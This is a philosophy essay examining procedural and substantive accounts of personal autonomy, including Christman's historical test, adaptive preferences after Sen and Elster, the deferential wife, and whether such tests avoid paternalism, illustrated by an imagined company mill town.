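Christman's test concerns whether a person resisted the process that produced her desire while it was under way, or would have resisted had she known about it. She need not approve of the desire, so a reluctant smoker who took up the habit knowingly passes. Few people watch their desires form, so most cases depend on the hypothetical condition. Beth was asleep when psychologists gave her the desire to kill George, but she was kind before then and would certainly have fought them had she known, so the desire is not her own. Chuck knowingly worked to make himself cruel and did not resist. An observer can distinguish the two cases without taking any view about killing, but has to accept that Chuck's cruelty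 may be autonomous.

The condition about inhibiting factors deals with manipulators who also suppress resistance, such as a hypnotist who tells his subject not to object. The theorist still has to say what inhibits reflection, so part of Dworkin's problem remains. But Christman does not rule out any way of forming a desire in itself. He says that for any process a critic names, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. An example would be a smoker who books a hypnotist to give her a distaste for cigarettes.

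Christman kept the requirement of rationality weak on purpose. A person's beliefs must contain no manifest inconsistencies, meaning beliefs that plainly could not all be true together. Her desires must also be transitive, so if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, she prefers tea to milk. Her beliefs can rest on poor evidence. The mill worker who thinks that unions shut mills, because she has read only about unions that did, is therefore minimally rational. Christman grants that some motives may come to light only in therapy, and he concludes that people need therapy to be autonomous with regard to those.

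### An addict by her own choice

Mele's main objection in 1993 was that a desire can start out as a person's own and stop being so. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience directly. She develops irresistible desires for the drug. Later she becomes convinced that the experiment is too dangerous and rationally judges that she should get rid of the desires immediately, but she can't.

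Alice did not resist developing her desire, since she brought it about herself. She is therefore autonomous with respect to it under Christman's conditions, and Weimer notes that she would always remain so. Mele thinks she plainly is not, because she is stuck with a desire she rationally wants to be without. He distinguishes between developing a desire autonomously, continuing to possess it autonomously, and being autonomous in how it influences what one does. A desire's history settles only whether it was developed autonomously. For continued possession, he proposed the further requirement that the person either can shed the desire or does not rationally judge it best to shed it.

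In correspondence that Mele reports, Christman said that he wanted the rationality condition to cover the person's present state as well as her past reflection. Mele called this a step in a promising direction. It is unclear whether it helps with Alice, because if rationality requires only consistent beliefs and transitive desires, a person can rationally have a craving and think it best to be rid of it. Christman's published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), extends the test from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. He also suggests there that defects of motivation have more to do with positive freedom, the power to put one's desires to good effect. But saying that Alice lacks freedom rather than autonomy seems only to relabel the problem, since her complaint is that she no longer governs part of her own mind.

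For a theorist of domination, Beth matters more than Alice. A contented person does not judge it best to shed her preference, so she always satisfies Mele's extra requirement. In 1995 Mele used a different idea, which Weimer sets out. Roughly, a person does not autonomously possess a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities to control her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. This condition applies to Beth but probably not to a reader of the company newspaper, who formed her opinion by reasoning about the stories in front of her and might drop it if she read a different paper for a year.

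### From resistance to alienation

Christman gradually replaced resistance with a different response in his test. His *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005) gives the example of a woman who is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in question. The test now requires her to judge her present devotion in light of its origin.

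Christman had already seen the need for this change in 1993. In a note to *Defending Historical Autonomy*, he remarked that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of his crotchety teacher. Under the 1991 conditions, a boy who resisted those methods throughout may not be autonomous in the love of music they gave him. Under the later version, his autonomy depends on his attitude to the music as an adult. He may think his upbringing was too strict and still accept how he turned out, unless it was so strict that he wants to disown the result.

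In Christman's test, alienation counts against autonomy, and it is much stronger than disapproval. A person alienated from a trait feels constricted by it, as though by an external force. Her motivation to act on it is weak or conflicted, and she wants to reject it and resist its effects. Someone who merely has mixed feelings about her loyalty to the mill is not alienated from it. Christman therefore does not require people to approve of their traits wholeheartedly, but he does require more than admitting that they have them.

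Christman also thinks that the capacity to reflect, the core of Dworkin's 1988 account, is not enough for autonomy. A person might never use it, and go on acting happily on traits that she would find unacceptable if she did. An unwilling addict might reflect clearly on his condition and be unable to change it. So Christman adds that an autonomous person must be able to alter the traits that alienate her, which gives the right answer about Alice. A person need not be able to alter the traits she accepts. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, Christman thinks that some commitments define people so completely that it would be unrealistic to require the ability to reject them.

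That book contains the fullest statement of the later test, which Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*. The test applies to a person's basic organising values and commitments. She must be competent to act on the commitment and have a general capacity to reflect critically on it. It must also be true that she would not be alienated from the commitment after sustained critical reflection on it, "over a variety of conditions" and in the light of an adequate description of how it arose. Christman now explains alienation as feeling and judging that the commitment cannot have a place in an acceptable story of her life, given who she takes herself to be over time. Finally, the reflection must be free of distortion. He presents these conditions as jointly sufficient for autonomy. A 2007 article, which Weimer quotes, has the same central idea.

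The reference to a variety of conditions seems to answer another worry from 1993, when Christman admitted that all sorts of accidental factors could affect what a person would do in a hypothetical situation. If she reflects on many occasions, an accidental factor on any one of them matters less.

### Two histories of one refusal

Two women at the mill, Ruth and Nora, turn down the union card for the same reason. Both think unions shut mills, and both are content with the company.

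Ruth grew up in a union family and started at the mill at twenty. She believed the local newspaper was fair, but the owner had told the editor to drop stories about strikes that ended in a raise. If she had known this at twenty, she would have cancelled her subscription. After ten years of reading the paper, she has changed her mind about unions, and she is proud of her work and her company house. If somebody showed her the owner's instructions today, she would say he should not have meddled, but she stands by her opinion.

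Nora joined a company course at twenty. The company paid a bonus for attending and said openly that it wanted to turn workers against unions. She noticed that she was starting to agree and did not mind. Since then a friend has lost a hand in an unguarded loom, and the union at a neighbouring mill has won guards for the machines there. Nora has never connected these events with the card. If she considered how she formed her opinion, she would be ashamed of having taken money for it and would want to give it up.

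Under the 1991 conditions, Ruth's refusal is not autonomous, because she would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. Nora's refusal is autonomous, because she did pay attention and did not resist. The later version reverses both verdicts if nothing distorts the women's reflection, since Nora would be alienated from her opinion and Ruth would not.

The earlier verdict on Ruth seems better to anyone who worries about power over what people want. The company kept something from her that would have stopped its influence. Under the later test, her refusal counts as her own because the influence worked so well. If the newspaper had only half convinced her, the discovery might have turned her against her opinion, and she would then have failed the test. Frankfurt's test has a similar problem, since it also detects influence only where some conflict remains.

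But the earlier test gives the wrong result when the company influences people first. Suppose that Ruth grew up in the company's school and at twenty would have burned a history of the labour movement. A friend lends her one without saying what it is. She reads it with growing interest and ends up joining the union. She would have resisted at the start if she had seen where this was heading, so her membership is not autonomous under the 1991 conditions. The condition about inhibited reflection does not change this result, because it applies only to a *lack* of resistance. Resistance counts against a new desire even when it comes from an upbringing that discouraged questions.

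Nora's case shows that failing a test of autonomy is not the same as being dominated. The company was open with her and she took its money. On the later view, she has an opinion that she would disown if she thought about it. That may be a reason to talk to her, but an observer would need more evidence to accuse the company of domination.

### What she would think if she reflected

Both versions depend on reflection that usually never happens and may not have a definite result. Ruth's reaction could depend on whether she learns about the owner's instructions in the week the company pays for her son's operation or in the week a foreman insults her. Christman includes a variety of conditions to even out such accidents. But if she would be alienated in some conditions and not in others, the observer needs to know how many of each settle the matter, and Christman gives no number in his statement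 of the conditions.

Christman's test also requires the history to be "adequately described". One could tell Ruth that the owner censored the news for ten years, or that he chose what to print, as owners do. Both descriptions are true, but she may react differently to them. Whoever describes the history, whether a historian, a union or an AI system, therefore has some influence over the verdict.

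Quante asks what standard the person in Christman's test is supposed to use when she reflects. If the standard is her own psychology, the imagined reflection can go wrong in the same ways as real reflection. If it is a set of general assumptions about what people need and want, the reflection is no longer tied to her biography, and the test included history to make that tie. Such assumptions would also tend to include a view about what is worth wanting, so the test would no longer be content-neutral.

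If the standard is Ruth's own, it comes from the same history as the opinion she is judging. Weimer argues that the later test will therefore struggle with people like Beth, because present values determine how a person would respond. This doesn't quite follow, since Beth and Chuck would be responding to different histories, and a manipulated person whose new values included a strong love of independence might well be horrified to hear about the psychologists. But Beth, who now regards morality as a system for weaklings, would more likely thank them. Whether the test detects the manipulation therefore depends on which values the manipulators chose, and sensible manipulators would choose values that lead their victims to approve of it. In 1991 Christman raised much the same objection to Robert Young, who thought that people are autonomous if they identify with their desires, or can get free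 of them, after becoming aware of how they were socialised. Christman replied that strong enough conditioning could survive this awareness. His own later test is closer to Young's than the 1991 version was, so it is more exposed to the objection.

Christman's defence is the condition that nothing may distort the reflection. He lists drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that keeps a person from considering other ideas, and schooling that severely limits her chances to raise questions. He wants to exclude factors that guarantee a particular result. The psychologists' work could count as one of these, and so could a sufficiently strict company school. Here, as Quante observes of similar cases, the verdict depends mainly on the condition about distortion and very little on the absence of alienation.

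The newspaper does not guarantee that Ruth's reflection is free of distortion. Distortion is a matter of degree, and ordinary psychology makes the degree hard to judge. Christman himself reviews evidence that people accept claims that fit their picture of themselves, resist claims that unsettle it, and look for flaws in unflattering evidence. Ruth is proud of her work and has already refused the card, so she would probably find reasons why the owner's instructions made no difference. Hardly anyone's reflection passes the test if this kind of bias counts as distortion, but the test favours whatever a person already thinks if it does not.

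Reflection can also err in the other direction. Christman's example is Jude, in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue while still married to his estranged wife. When Jude reflects, his Christian upbringing leads him to describe this love as friendly concern, and he becomes alienated from what is clearly his deepest attachment. Christman answers that the test does not require accurate self-knowledge. In politics, he says, people should speak for their own values because it is their place to do so, even if others sometimes understand them better. This is a good reason to count Ruth's vote, but a weaker reason to accept her account of what the newspaper did to her, because she can be wrong about causes.

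### How much alienation is too much

Quante also thinks that the later condition is too easy to meet. Christman sometimes writes as if any alienation defeats autonomy and sometimes as if only deep alienation does, the kind that leaves a person unable to present a settled sense of herself to others. If any alienation counts, people have to be almost as wholehearted as in the accounts that Christman rejected as too demanding, but if only deep alienation counts, nearly everyone passes. Quante finds no criterion in Christman for the cases in between.

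One would expect such cases in a company town. A worker might know that the newspaper has slanted her views, feel uneasy about it and sometimes wish she thought differently, yet go to work, raise her children and tell a coherent story about her life. She is not deeply alienated from her refusal. Whether she refuses autonomously depends on how much alienation the test allows, and nobody has set that threshold.

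Quante denies that a negative verdict on one's own trait is in itself a sign of lost autonomy, since someone who examines a trait and dislikes it is exercising autonomy. He values the capacity for critical self-evaluation, and he thinks deep alienation is a problem because it disables people. He also regrets that Christman turned alienation into a purely psychological state. In an older use, which Quante finds in Marx, the term also covers social arrangements that make it hard for people to develop such capacities. An observer could call the mill alienating in this sense without first finding a worker who feels estranged.

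His own remedy is to stop looking for a complete list of conditions. Observers should presume that people are autonomous and withdraw the presumption only for a specific reason, which is what he means by calling people autonomous "by default". In the mill example, the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that Ruth's refusal is not hers, and they would have to produce something like the owner's instructions to the editor. That is a sensible rule for people who might interfere with her. But it leaves open which reasons are good enough, and where power has worked unseen, observers may have no reason to offer.

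### Preferences that change

Ruth at twenty and Ruth at thirty disagree about unions, and the two versions of Christman's test differ mainly in whose judgment counts. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, shows how general this difficulty is. If autonomy requires people to endorse their preferences on reflection, a theorist has to specify when they must do so. If they must endorse a preference while they have it, a contented addict counts as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If they must have endorsed it earlier, many people who go through a profound change fail the test. Pettigrew describes someone who does not want children and whose life is full of close friends and volunteer work. If he adopted a child, he would come to value raising it above his friendships and volunteering, a preference he does not endorse now.

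The 1991 conditions handle this case better than Pettigrew's choice of times suggests, because they ask whether people resist the process of change rather than whether they endorse its result. Someone who adopts a child knowing that parenthood will change him does not resist the change. A person who values independence and joins the police, aware that recruits usually grow more conformist, does not resist it either.

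Pettigrew then supposes that the government wants more adoptions and pushes him into one with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. Months later he loves the child, and when he learns what the government did, he says he is glad. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, which steers people's choices without removing options, is acceptable if the people nudged would approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew's case passes this test, but he thinks the government's methods are still incompatible with autonomy. He draws here on work by L. A. Paul and Sunstein.

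The example is also a problem for Christman's later version. The father reflects on the full history and is not alienated, and by then no subliminal message is distorting his thoughts. One reply is that he has two attitudes with different histories. His love for the child grew out of months of looking after it and is his own, while his decision to adopt came from the messages. Christman's test applies to one attitude at a time, so the observer can judge them separately. But the father isn't alienated from the decision either, because he now sees it in light of the love it led to. Only the 1991 conditions, which depend on what he would have resisted at the time, imply what most people want to say, that his decision to adopt was not autonomous.

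Another question is whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to the successive selves that make her up. Pettigrew's example is a man who installs an app that logs him off social media after five minutes, because he knows that once online he will want to stay for thirty. If he is one person, he is governing himself, but if he is a series of selves, his earlier self has taken an option away from his later one. Similarly, if Ruth signed a pledge at twenty never to leave the union, it is unclear whether this would protect or restrict her autonomy at thirty.

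For rational choice, Pettigrew favours a weighted average, in which each self decides by combining its own preferences with those of the person's past and future selves. He leaves the weights open and does not extend the proposal to autonomy. Anyone combining Ruth's judgement at twenty with her judgement at thirty would need a reason for choosing particular weights. Her exposure to the company's newspaper between those ages seems relevant, but it is not enough by itself to disqualify the older Ruth's judgement, because she has also spent ten years at the mill and may have learned something there.

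## Preferences adapted to oppression

Theorists turn to real interests when people seem to accept what harms them. The economist Amartya Sen found an example in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949), a survey of people around Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows reported far less ill health than widowers, although the widows were more deprived. The India Forum (2024) describes norms that still restrict what Indian widows eat and wear, where they go and what work they do.

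Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains why deprived people may not complain. They may be used to inequality or unaware that it could change, and limiting their desires to what seems feasible spares them disappointment. If one measures a deprived woman's welfare by her happiness or satisfied desires, she seems hardly deprived. But undernourishment is bad for her whether or not she complains. Death rates can also reveal deprivation that people do not report. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care, yet India had only 935 women per thousand men in 1981, down from 972 in 1901. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched the African average.

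The Singur answers therefore show that self-reports can be a poor guide to which of two groups is worse off, but they do not show why. A widow may have compared herself with other widows and believed she was well, or she may have known she was ill and thought it improper to say so. Deprivation has affected her judgement only in the first case.

The widows' answers show even less about autonomy. They are opinions about health, which are different from preferences. A woman can believe she is well and still want more food. Sen also distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which includes goals other than her own welfare. A widow who gives her rice to her grandchildren may be badly fed and still be doing what she would choose on reflection. Sen adds that such devotion, when it comes with no sense of one's own interests, helps to keep unequal households going. That is a claim about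 the effects of her devotion, and a procedural test of autonomy also requires evidence of how she came to want what she wants.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives the standard account of how deprivation changes what people want. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) sets out this account and tries to repair it. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour and stops wanting them. His preference has changed because the grapes are out of reach, but he thinks it has changed because of how they taste. Elster held that preferences formed this way, without the person's awareness, are not autonomous. He contrasted them with character planning, in which a person sees that her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have.

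Elster did not define autonomy, but treated it as whatever remains after removing the desires produced by sour grapes and a few similar mechanisms. As Colburn points out, this is circular, because explaining why those mechanisms belong on the list requires knowing what autonomy is. The problem with the mechanisms can't be that they are unconscious either, since people rarely get hungry or sleepy on purpose and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

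Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. This requires a disposition to endorse one's commitments on reflection, and independence, which is much the same as Dworkin's procedural independence. Colburn partly answers Dworkin's question about which influences destroy independence. A commitment lacks independence if its explanation is covert, meaning that the explanation would no longer hold if the person knew about it.

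Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film, and a customer buys some at the interval because, she says, she fancies it. If she learns about the frames, she may find another reason to want the ice cream, or she may come to regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a desire she sincerely takes to be her own. Similarly, the fox cannot go on believing the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because he can't reach them. By contrast, a hungry person who deliberately learns to like cheap food knows why she likes it.

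Colburn's argument improves on Dworkin's list because it gives a single reason for objecting to hypnosis, subliminal messages and sour grapes, without requiring an opinion on whether grapes are worth having. But it seems not to cover many of the people Sen had in mind. Imagine two widows whose households stopped giving them sweets when their husbands died. The first says that she never much liked sweets. She is in the fox's position, so Colburn's argument applies to her. The second says that she used to love sweets but stopped wanting them when she was widowed, because sweets are not for widows. She knows why she doesn't want them, and knowing this doesn't stop it from being the reason. The influence on her is therefore not covert, although she has adapted more thoroughly than the first widow.

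Colburn could reply that the second widow's acceptance of the custom may itself have a covert explanation, and he does allow for this with higher-order preferences. But suppose she is equally open about the custom, and says her mother taught it to her and she is glad of it. An honest man might say the same about his honesty. If knowing about his upbringing makes his preference autonomous, knowing about hers makes her preference autonomous too. Colburn's condition tests whether people are mistaken about themselves, and some oppressed people are not.

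Colburn also notes David Zimmerman's worry about people who consciously eliminate their desires because their options are terrible. He can say that something else is wrong with their situation, and I think that is the right answer.

The condition does better with the lace makers of Narsapur, whom Sen describes from a study by Maria Mies. They made lace for the world market, but the trade recruited them as housewives working in their spare time. They came to believe that lacemaking was not real work, so they could not bargain for a fair wage. A lace maker who learned that this belief was keeping her pay down would probably find it hard to go on holding it just because everyone around her did. The case is close to what Lukes meant by power over what people want.

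Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, argues that ignorance impairs autonomy equally whether it comes from deliberate deception or a mislabelled bottle. If so, an observer who wants to accuse the lace traders needs evidence about both the traders and the women.

### The deferential wife and the willing slave

The standard counterexample to procedural tests comes from the philosopher Thomas Hill, quoted in Knutzen's *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020). A wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and has sex whenever he is in the mood. He does not defer to her about other things in return. She tends not to form interests, values or ideals of her own. No law forces her to do any of this, and she is glad and proud to serve him.

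The deferential woman can pass every test described so far. She endorses her deference without reservation, which satisfies Frankfurt's test. If nobody hypnotised or deceived her, she has a good claim to Dworkin's procedural independence. She did not resist her upbringing and would not feel alienated from its results, so she can meet both versions of Christman's conditions. If she says openly that she learned to defer from her mother, she also avoids Colburn's objection.

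The willing slave, whom Dworkin was prepared to call autonomous, is a starker case of the same problem. Kristinsson (2000), in *The Limits of Neutrality*, quotes Christman as similarly holding that a person could autonomously form any desire, however slavish. Kristinsson also cites a 1997 magazine article about Mauritania's 90,000 slaves, who according to its headline did not even protest. That example needs care, because a slave who does not protest may simply be afraid.

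Dworkin would call the deferential wife autonomous because she defers by choice, which helps to explain why her friends may not rescue her as they might rescue a slave. Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund think her autonomy is defective even though nobody imposed the deference on her.

Natalie Stoljar argues that procedural tests get cases like this one wrong because they rely on faculties that oppression has shaped. Applied here, her argument is that the wife has absorbed the norm that a woman's worth lies in serving her husband. The norm is false, but she has absorbed it too completely to see that. More reflection will not help, because she uses the norm as her standard when she reflects.

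Stoljar's argument explains well why the wife's sincerity is not reassuring, but it combines two claims that need different support. The first, that the norm is false, is a judgement about how women should live, so the test is substantive. The second, that she cannot see that the norm is false, is about her abilities and may not be true of her. Some women know the feminist case against deference, can state it fairly and reject it. Stoljar's argument does not apply to them unless one treats the rejection itself as proof that they cannot see that the norm is false.

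### Kristinsson's condition on obedience

Kristinsson wants a "weakly substantive" account of autonomy. Theorists usually call an account weakly substantive when it restricts the attitudes or capacities a person brings to her choices, and strongly substantive when it rules out particular choices. Kristinsson's example is Fatma, a submissive woman who obeys unconditionally. She may reflect, but the only value that counts when she does is her idea of herself as submissive, which requires her to disregard all her other values.

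Kristinsson thinks that autonomous action must respond to the person's own sense of what is important, which he takes to consist of many connected commitments and feelings rather than one ruling judgement. He compares Fatma with Abraham, who was prepared to sacrifice his son when God commanded it. Both obey unconditionally, but Abraham, unlike Fatma, has a reason that makes sense in light of his other beliefs, namely that God's judgement is infallible. So one might say that he autonomously decided to stop acting autonomously whenever he and God disagreed.

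An observer can apply this by asking whether there is anything the wife would refuse to do. If she would not hit her children on her husband's orders, her other values still influence her conduct. If she would do anything he ordered, it is hard to find a self whose autonomy the observer should respect. The observer can then ask whether her own values have any influence over smaller matters. Hill says that the wife in his example tends not to form values of her own, so she is probably closer to Fatma than to Abraham.

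Defenders of content-neutral tests may object that Kristinsson rules out a particular choice, to obey unconditionally. He replies in effect that their own tests rule out something similar. Dworkin cannot count a person as autonomous if her reflection leads her to stop reflecting for good, even if nothing was wrong with how she reached that decision. Someone might autonomously choose a lobotomy, but she would not be autonomous after it. This seems right, and it means that no test of autonomy can be neutral about the choice to give up whatever the test requires. This exception to neutrality is small, and it follows from what autonomy is rather than from a view about the good life.

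The account handles Fatma's case, but not that of a wife who has a rich inner life and many values that all favour deference. A religious woman, for example, might have thought hard about marriage and concluded that wives should obey. Kristinsson has no reason to call her less autonomous than Abraham.

### Knutzen's parity argument

Knutzen requires more than this. He calls a view of autonomy formal if it places no restrictions on what a person chooses and no substantive restrictions on the capacities she uses to choose. On his own kind of view, a person can in principle choose anything autonomously, but only if she has the capacity to appreciate and respond to genuine reasons and values.

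Knutzen first argues that autonomous people are responsible for what they do. Formal tests can show that a choice expresses a person's character, which supports one sort of responsibility. But Knutzen thinks autonomy needs a stronger sort, in which it is fair to let the person live with the consequences. He compares someone who cannot tell good reasons from bad to a blindfolded darts player, whose aim it would be odd to criticise. He asks readers to imagine a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. Her claim to be left alone seems stronger if she appreciates the danger and its importance than if she merely has a settled outlook of her own.

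His second argument concerns ignorance. Most people accept that a smoker who does not know the risks is less autonomous in smoking than one who does. Another smoker might know every medical fact but not realize that her health gives her any reason to stop. Knutzen sees no good reason to treat her differently from the smoker who does not know the risks, since she is also ignorant of something that bears on her choice. He concludes that if ignorance of facts impairs autonomy, ignorance of values should too.

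The parallel applies to oppression. The mill worker who has never read about a successful strike lacks a fact, whereas the wife in Hill's example might know every relevant fact and still be unable to see that her own interests matter as much as her husband's.

I think the parity argument is weaker than it looks. In one of Knutzen's examples of factual ignorance, an investment company deceives Connie about the plans it offers. Her ignorance matters because she wants a secure retirement and the deception defeats that aim. We can see that she has lost control without evaluating the aim. The wife's supposed ignorance of her own worth does not obviously defeat any aim of hers, so a formal theorist has a principled reason to treat the two cases differently. Knutzen could answer that almost everyone wants to live well, and not just to satisfy whatever desires she has, so someone who is wrong about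 what living well involves fails to achieve her own aim, much as Connie does. This answer works for a wife who asks herself whether she is living well, as many people do, but not for one who cares only whether her husband is happy.

Knutzen's third argument is that people have reason to promote autonomy, and formal tests don't explain why. Parents want their children to have worthwhile options and to be able to recognise them as worthwhile. It is less clear why anyone should want a child to grow up with well-ordered higher-order desires. The point is fair, but it concerns what makes autonomy valuable. A theorist of domination could accept it and still use a thinner idea of autonomy to decide whose preferences are their own.

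Knutzen's view does not imply a verdict on the wife. She might have the capacity to recognise good reasons and simply have made a mistake. To show that she lacks the capacity, one would have to see how she judges other things, such as her sister's marriage or a friend's quarrel with an employer. If she notices at once that her sister's husband is exploiting her sister, she evidently has the capacity, and one can ask why she does not use it at home. An observer who instead infers the incapacity from her deference is again judging the preference by its content.

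### What the procedural accounts can say

Christman does not try to exclude every slavish desire, and he has suggested that someone who autonomously chose the factors that now inhibit her autonomy acts autonomously under their influence. He says that where autonomy requires certain values, it is because its conditions require them, and it does not matter whether the values are correct. He also thinks that a person reflects adequately only if she can realistically imagine choosing otherwise.

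This last requirement excludes a wife who cannot conceive of a marriage in which she has opinions, without relying on a judgement about marriage. It has less effect on a wife who can picture other marriages and finds them repellent. Christman would then ask whether she would be alienated from her deference if she reflected on its history. Kristinsson points out that the beliefs and desires she would bring to this reflection may themselves be adaptive. Beth's implanted values raise the same difficulty, though nobody need have implanted the wife's beliefs and desires.

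Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, drops the non-alienation condition partly for this reason. Her example is a woman who chooses crippling stilettos, understands the gender norms and economic forces behind the choice, may market such shoes for a living, and feels no alienation. The condition can also be too strict. Walsh describes a career-minded mother who resents having to juggle her job and her children but is not alienated from her choices.

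Walsh keeps a condition of competence, which a person meets if she can appraise her own life and her choice is not wholly traceable to some outside force. She also borrows Westlund's condition of dialogical reflection, the ability to engage with perspectives other than one's own and to answer for one's choices. Walsh applies both conditions when a person acquires a preference, while she keeps it, and as she carries it into the future. Autonomy comes in degrees on this account, with a threshold at the capacity to perceive whatever options exist and connect them to one's own life, values or goals.

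Under dialogical reflection, whether the second widow passes depends on how she explains herself. Asked why she eats no sweets, she says that widows don't. If she gives that answer to every further question, she fails, because Walsh does not accept a justification that always falls back on social pressure, dogma or another person's conclusions. She passes if she can say what plain food means to her and can take seriously a widow who eats as she likes. Neither Colburn's condition nor a search for alienation can distinguish these two cases. Dialogical reflection also gives a sensible verdict on Hill's wife, who passes if she can explain why she defers and fails if she can only repeat what her husband thinks. However, people who have never had to justify themselves may do badly in the conversation for lack of practice. Walsh allows the dialogue to take place in a person's head, which is fairer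 to inarticulate people but leaves an observer with little evidence.

Looking at the past can also show how a person's autonomy changes over time. Walsh describes a student who chooses nursing after weighing up other subjects. Earlier, her family praised her for looking after a sick sibling, and her school counsellor steered her towards nursing. Walsh says these pressures may have reduced her autonomy when she first formed the preference, but that she may still choose nursing autonomously now. Another woman treasures her own arranged marriage but refuses to arrange one for her daughter. Using Walsh's timeline, an observer can say both that she was coerced into the marriage and that she now stays in it autonomously.

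Nearly everyone's preferences begin to form in childhood, with little competence or reflection, so early deficits in these do not by themselves show oppression. Walsh gives special attention to choices that leave some social groups worse off than others, such as the choice of badly paid work. Identifying those choices requires knowing which outcomes are disadvantages. This does not make her test of autonomy substantive, but deciding where to apply it depends on a judgement about people's interests. Walsh concedes that oppressive socialisation may shape a person's assessment of her own past.

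On the willing slave, Walsh follows John Stuart Mill, who objected that a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty. A person may autonomously submit today and every day after, but she must remain able to perceive that she could do otherwise. Walsh compares her with a nun who vows obedience for life. The nun's vow is a prediction about what her future self will choose, and her obedience stays autonomous as long as she keeps choosing it.

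Walsh explains well why the enslaved life is not autonomous, but her account does less to discredit the original decision. By her own threshold, a choice is autonomous when it is made if the person shows enough competence and reflection, and the decision to become a slave could meet that standard. Walsh objects to making the decision irrevocable. Other people make it irrevocable by enforcing it against someone who has changed her mind, and an observer can condemn them without finding fault in how that person first chose.

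One version of the wife meets even Walsh's conditions. She has considered other marriages, can answer questions about her own, and would refuse some of her husband's demands, yet she still defers to him about nearly everything. Marina Oshana would deny that she is fully autonomous, because a person who abdicates her choices is not living autonomously even if she could. Michael Garnett, whom Walsh also discusses, calls such lives "ghost-written" but accepts that a woman may have chosen hers autonomously. I think the procedural theorists are right about this wife's preference. An observer can still ask whether she could leave without losing her home, and whether her husband would punish her if she stopped deferring. If she would lose her home or be punished, he has power over her that her deference has so far given him no reason to use.

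## Whether procedural tests avoid paternalism

An observer can decide that the deferential wife's preference is not her own without interfering with her. Whether procedural tests avoid paternalism depends on whether a test judges what people want, who decides that someone has failed it, and what others may do as a result.

Suppose a government labour board investigates the mill. It applies Christman's later test to everyone who has refused the union card, asking how each would react to the full history of the company newspaper. The board has no opinion about unions. It concludes that forty refusals are not the workers' own and enrols those forty workers in the union. The test is content-neutral, yet the board has overridden forty decisions for the good of the people who made them. If it had also examined the workers who signed because the organiser lied to them, it would have cancelled their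 memberships too, which would have been more even-handed but also more intrusive.

A substantive judgement, on the other hand, can be harmless. A doctor may think smoking is bad for a patient and do nothing about it except say so when asked.

Content-neutrality also leaves open who decides. Christman's test gives the worker a large part in the decision, because the result depends on her own reaction. But few people go through the reflection the test describes, so the board has to predict how she would react. Benton's objection that an observer ends up speaking for her therefore still applies. If the board instead gave each worker the last word on whether her refusal is her own, the worker whom the company hypnotised would overrule the board, and the test would reveal nothing she could not already see.

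### What a failed test permits

Liberals usually object to paternalism because it overrides autonomous choices, so the objection gives less protection to choices that aren't autonomous. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* describes Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism, which forbids interfering with an adult's voluntary choices about her own life, however harmful, but allows others to protect her from harm she does not choose voluntarily. The usual example is Mill's man who is about to step onto a rotten bridge. A passer-by may stop him to make sure he knows it is rotten.

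Christman (2013), in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, compares this view to a door that a person's autonomy closes to interference and her lack of autonomy opens. A theorist who finds that a contented mill worker's refusal is not her own therefore removes her protection against anyone who wants to run her life. The permission to interfere can also extend beyond people found to lack autonomy. Begon points out that soft paternalists may interfere with people just to check whether a choice is voluntary, and may ban an activity altogether because people often take it up involuntarily.

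The best reply is that finding the worker's refusal not to be her own removes one reason against overriding her but gives no reason to do so. Joining might not be her own choice either. Nobody yet knows what she would want, so the obvious remedy is to fix whatever distorted her choice and then ask her again. The board could stop the owner from instructing the editor, tell readers what he did, and reopen the evening class on labour law. Her answer would then be final, even if she still refused the card.

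Changing the conditions of a choice can still be paternalist. Begon reports Seana Shiffrin's view that people act paternalistically when they substitute their judgement for someone else's, in a matter that is properly hers, because they think their own is better. Even without force, giving someone an option she has said she does not want can be enough. Many workers like the newspaper as it is. If the board brings in a second one because it does not trust them to read critically, Shiffrin would object, although nobody has lost an option. But the board can instead argue that the owner secretly withheld news from people who relied on him for it. That wronged them whatever they would have concluded, and the board would be expressing distrust of the owner rather than his readers. This reply is weaker where there is no wrongdoer, for example when people have scaled down their wants to fit a poor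 town.

It also assumes there is time to ask again. If a patient refuses an operation while confused and will die within the hour without it, somebody has to decide now.

### Where to set the bar

Christman argues that autonomy can bar paternalism only if it is all or nothing, because the bar itself cannot vary in degree. But the conditions that make a choice autonomous do vary in degree. On Feinberg's account, a fully voluntary choice is made without coercion, with knowledge of the relevant facts, in a settled state of mind, and after careful and correct reasoning. Hardly any decisions meet this standard, so one has to say how voluntary a choice must be to rule out paternalism.

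Suppose the board requires only that a worker understands what the card is and that nobody has hypnotised her. Nearly everyone passes, and the board never notices the newspaper's influence. If the board also requires that she has seen a fair selection of the evidence and thought about it without bias, nearly everyone fails, including most union members and probably most of the board. A stricter test therefore detects more influence but exposes more people to interference.

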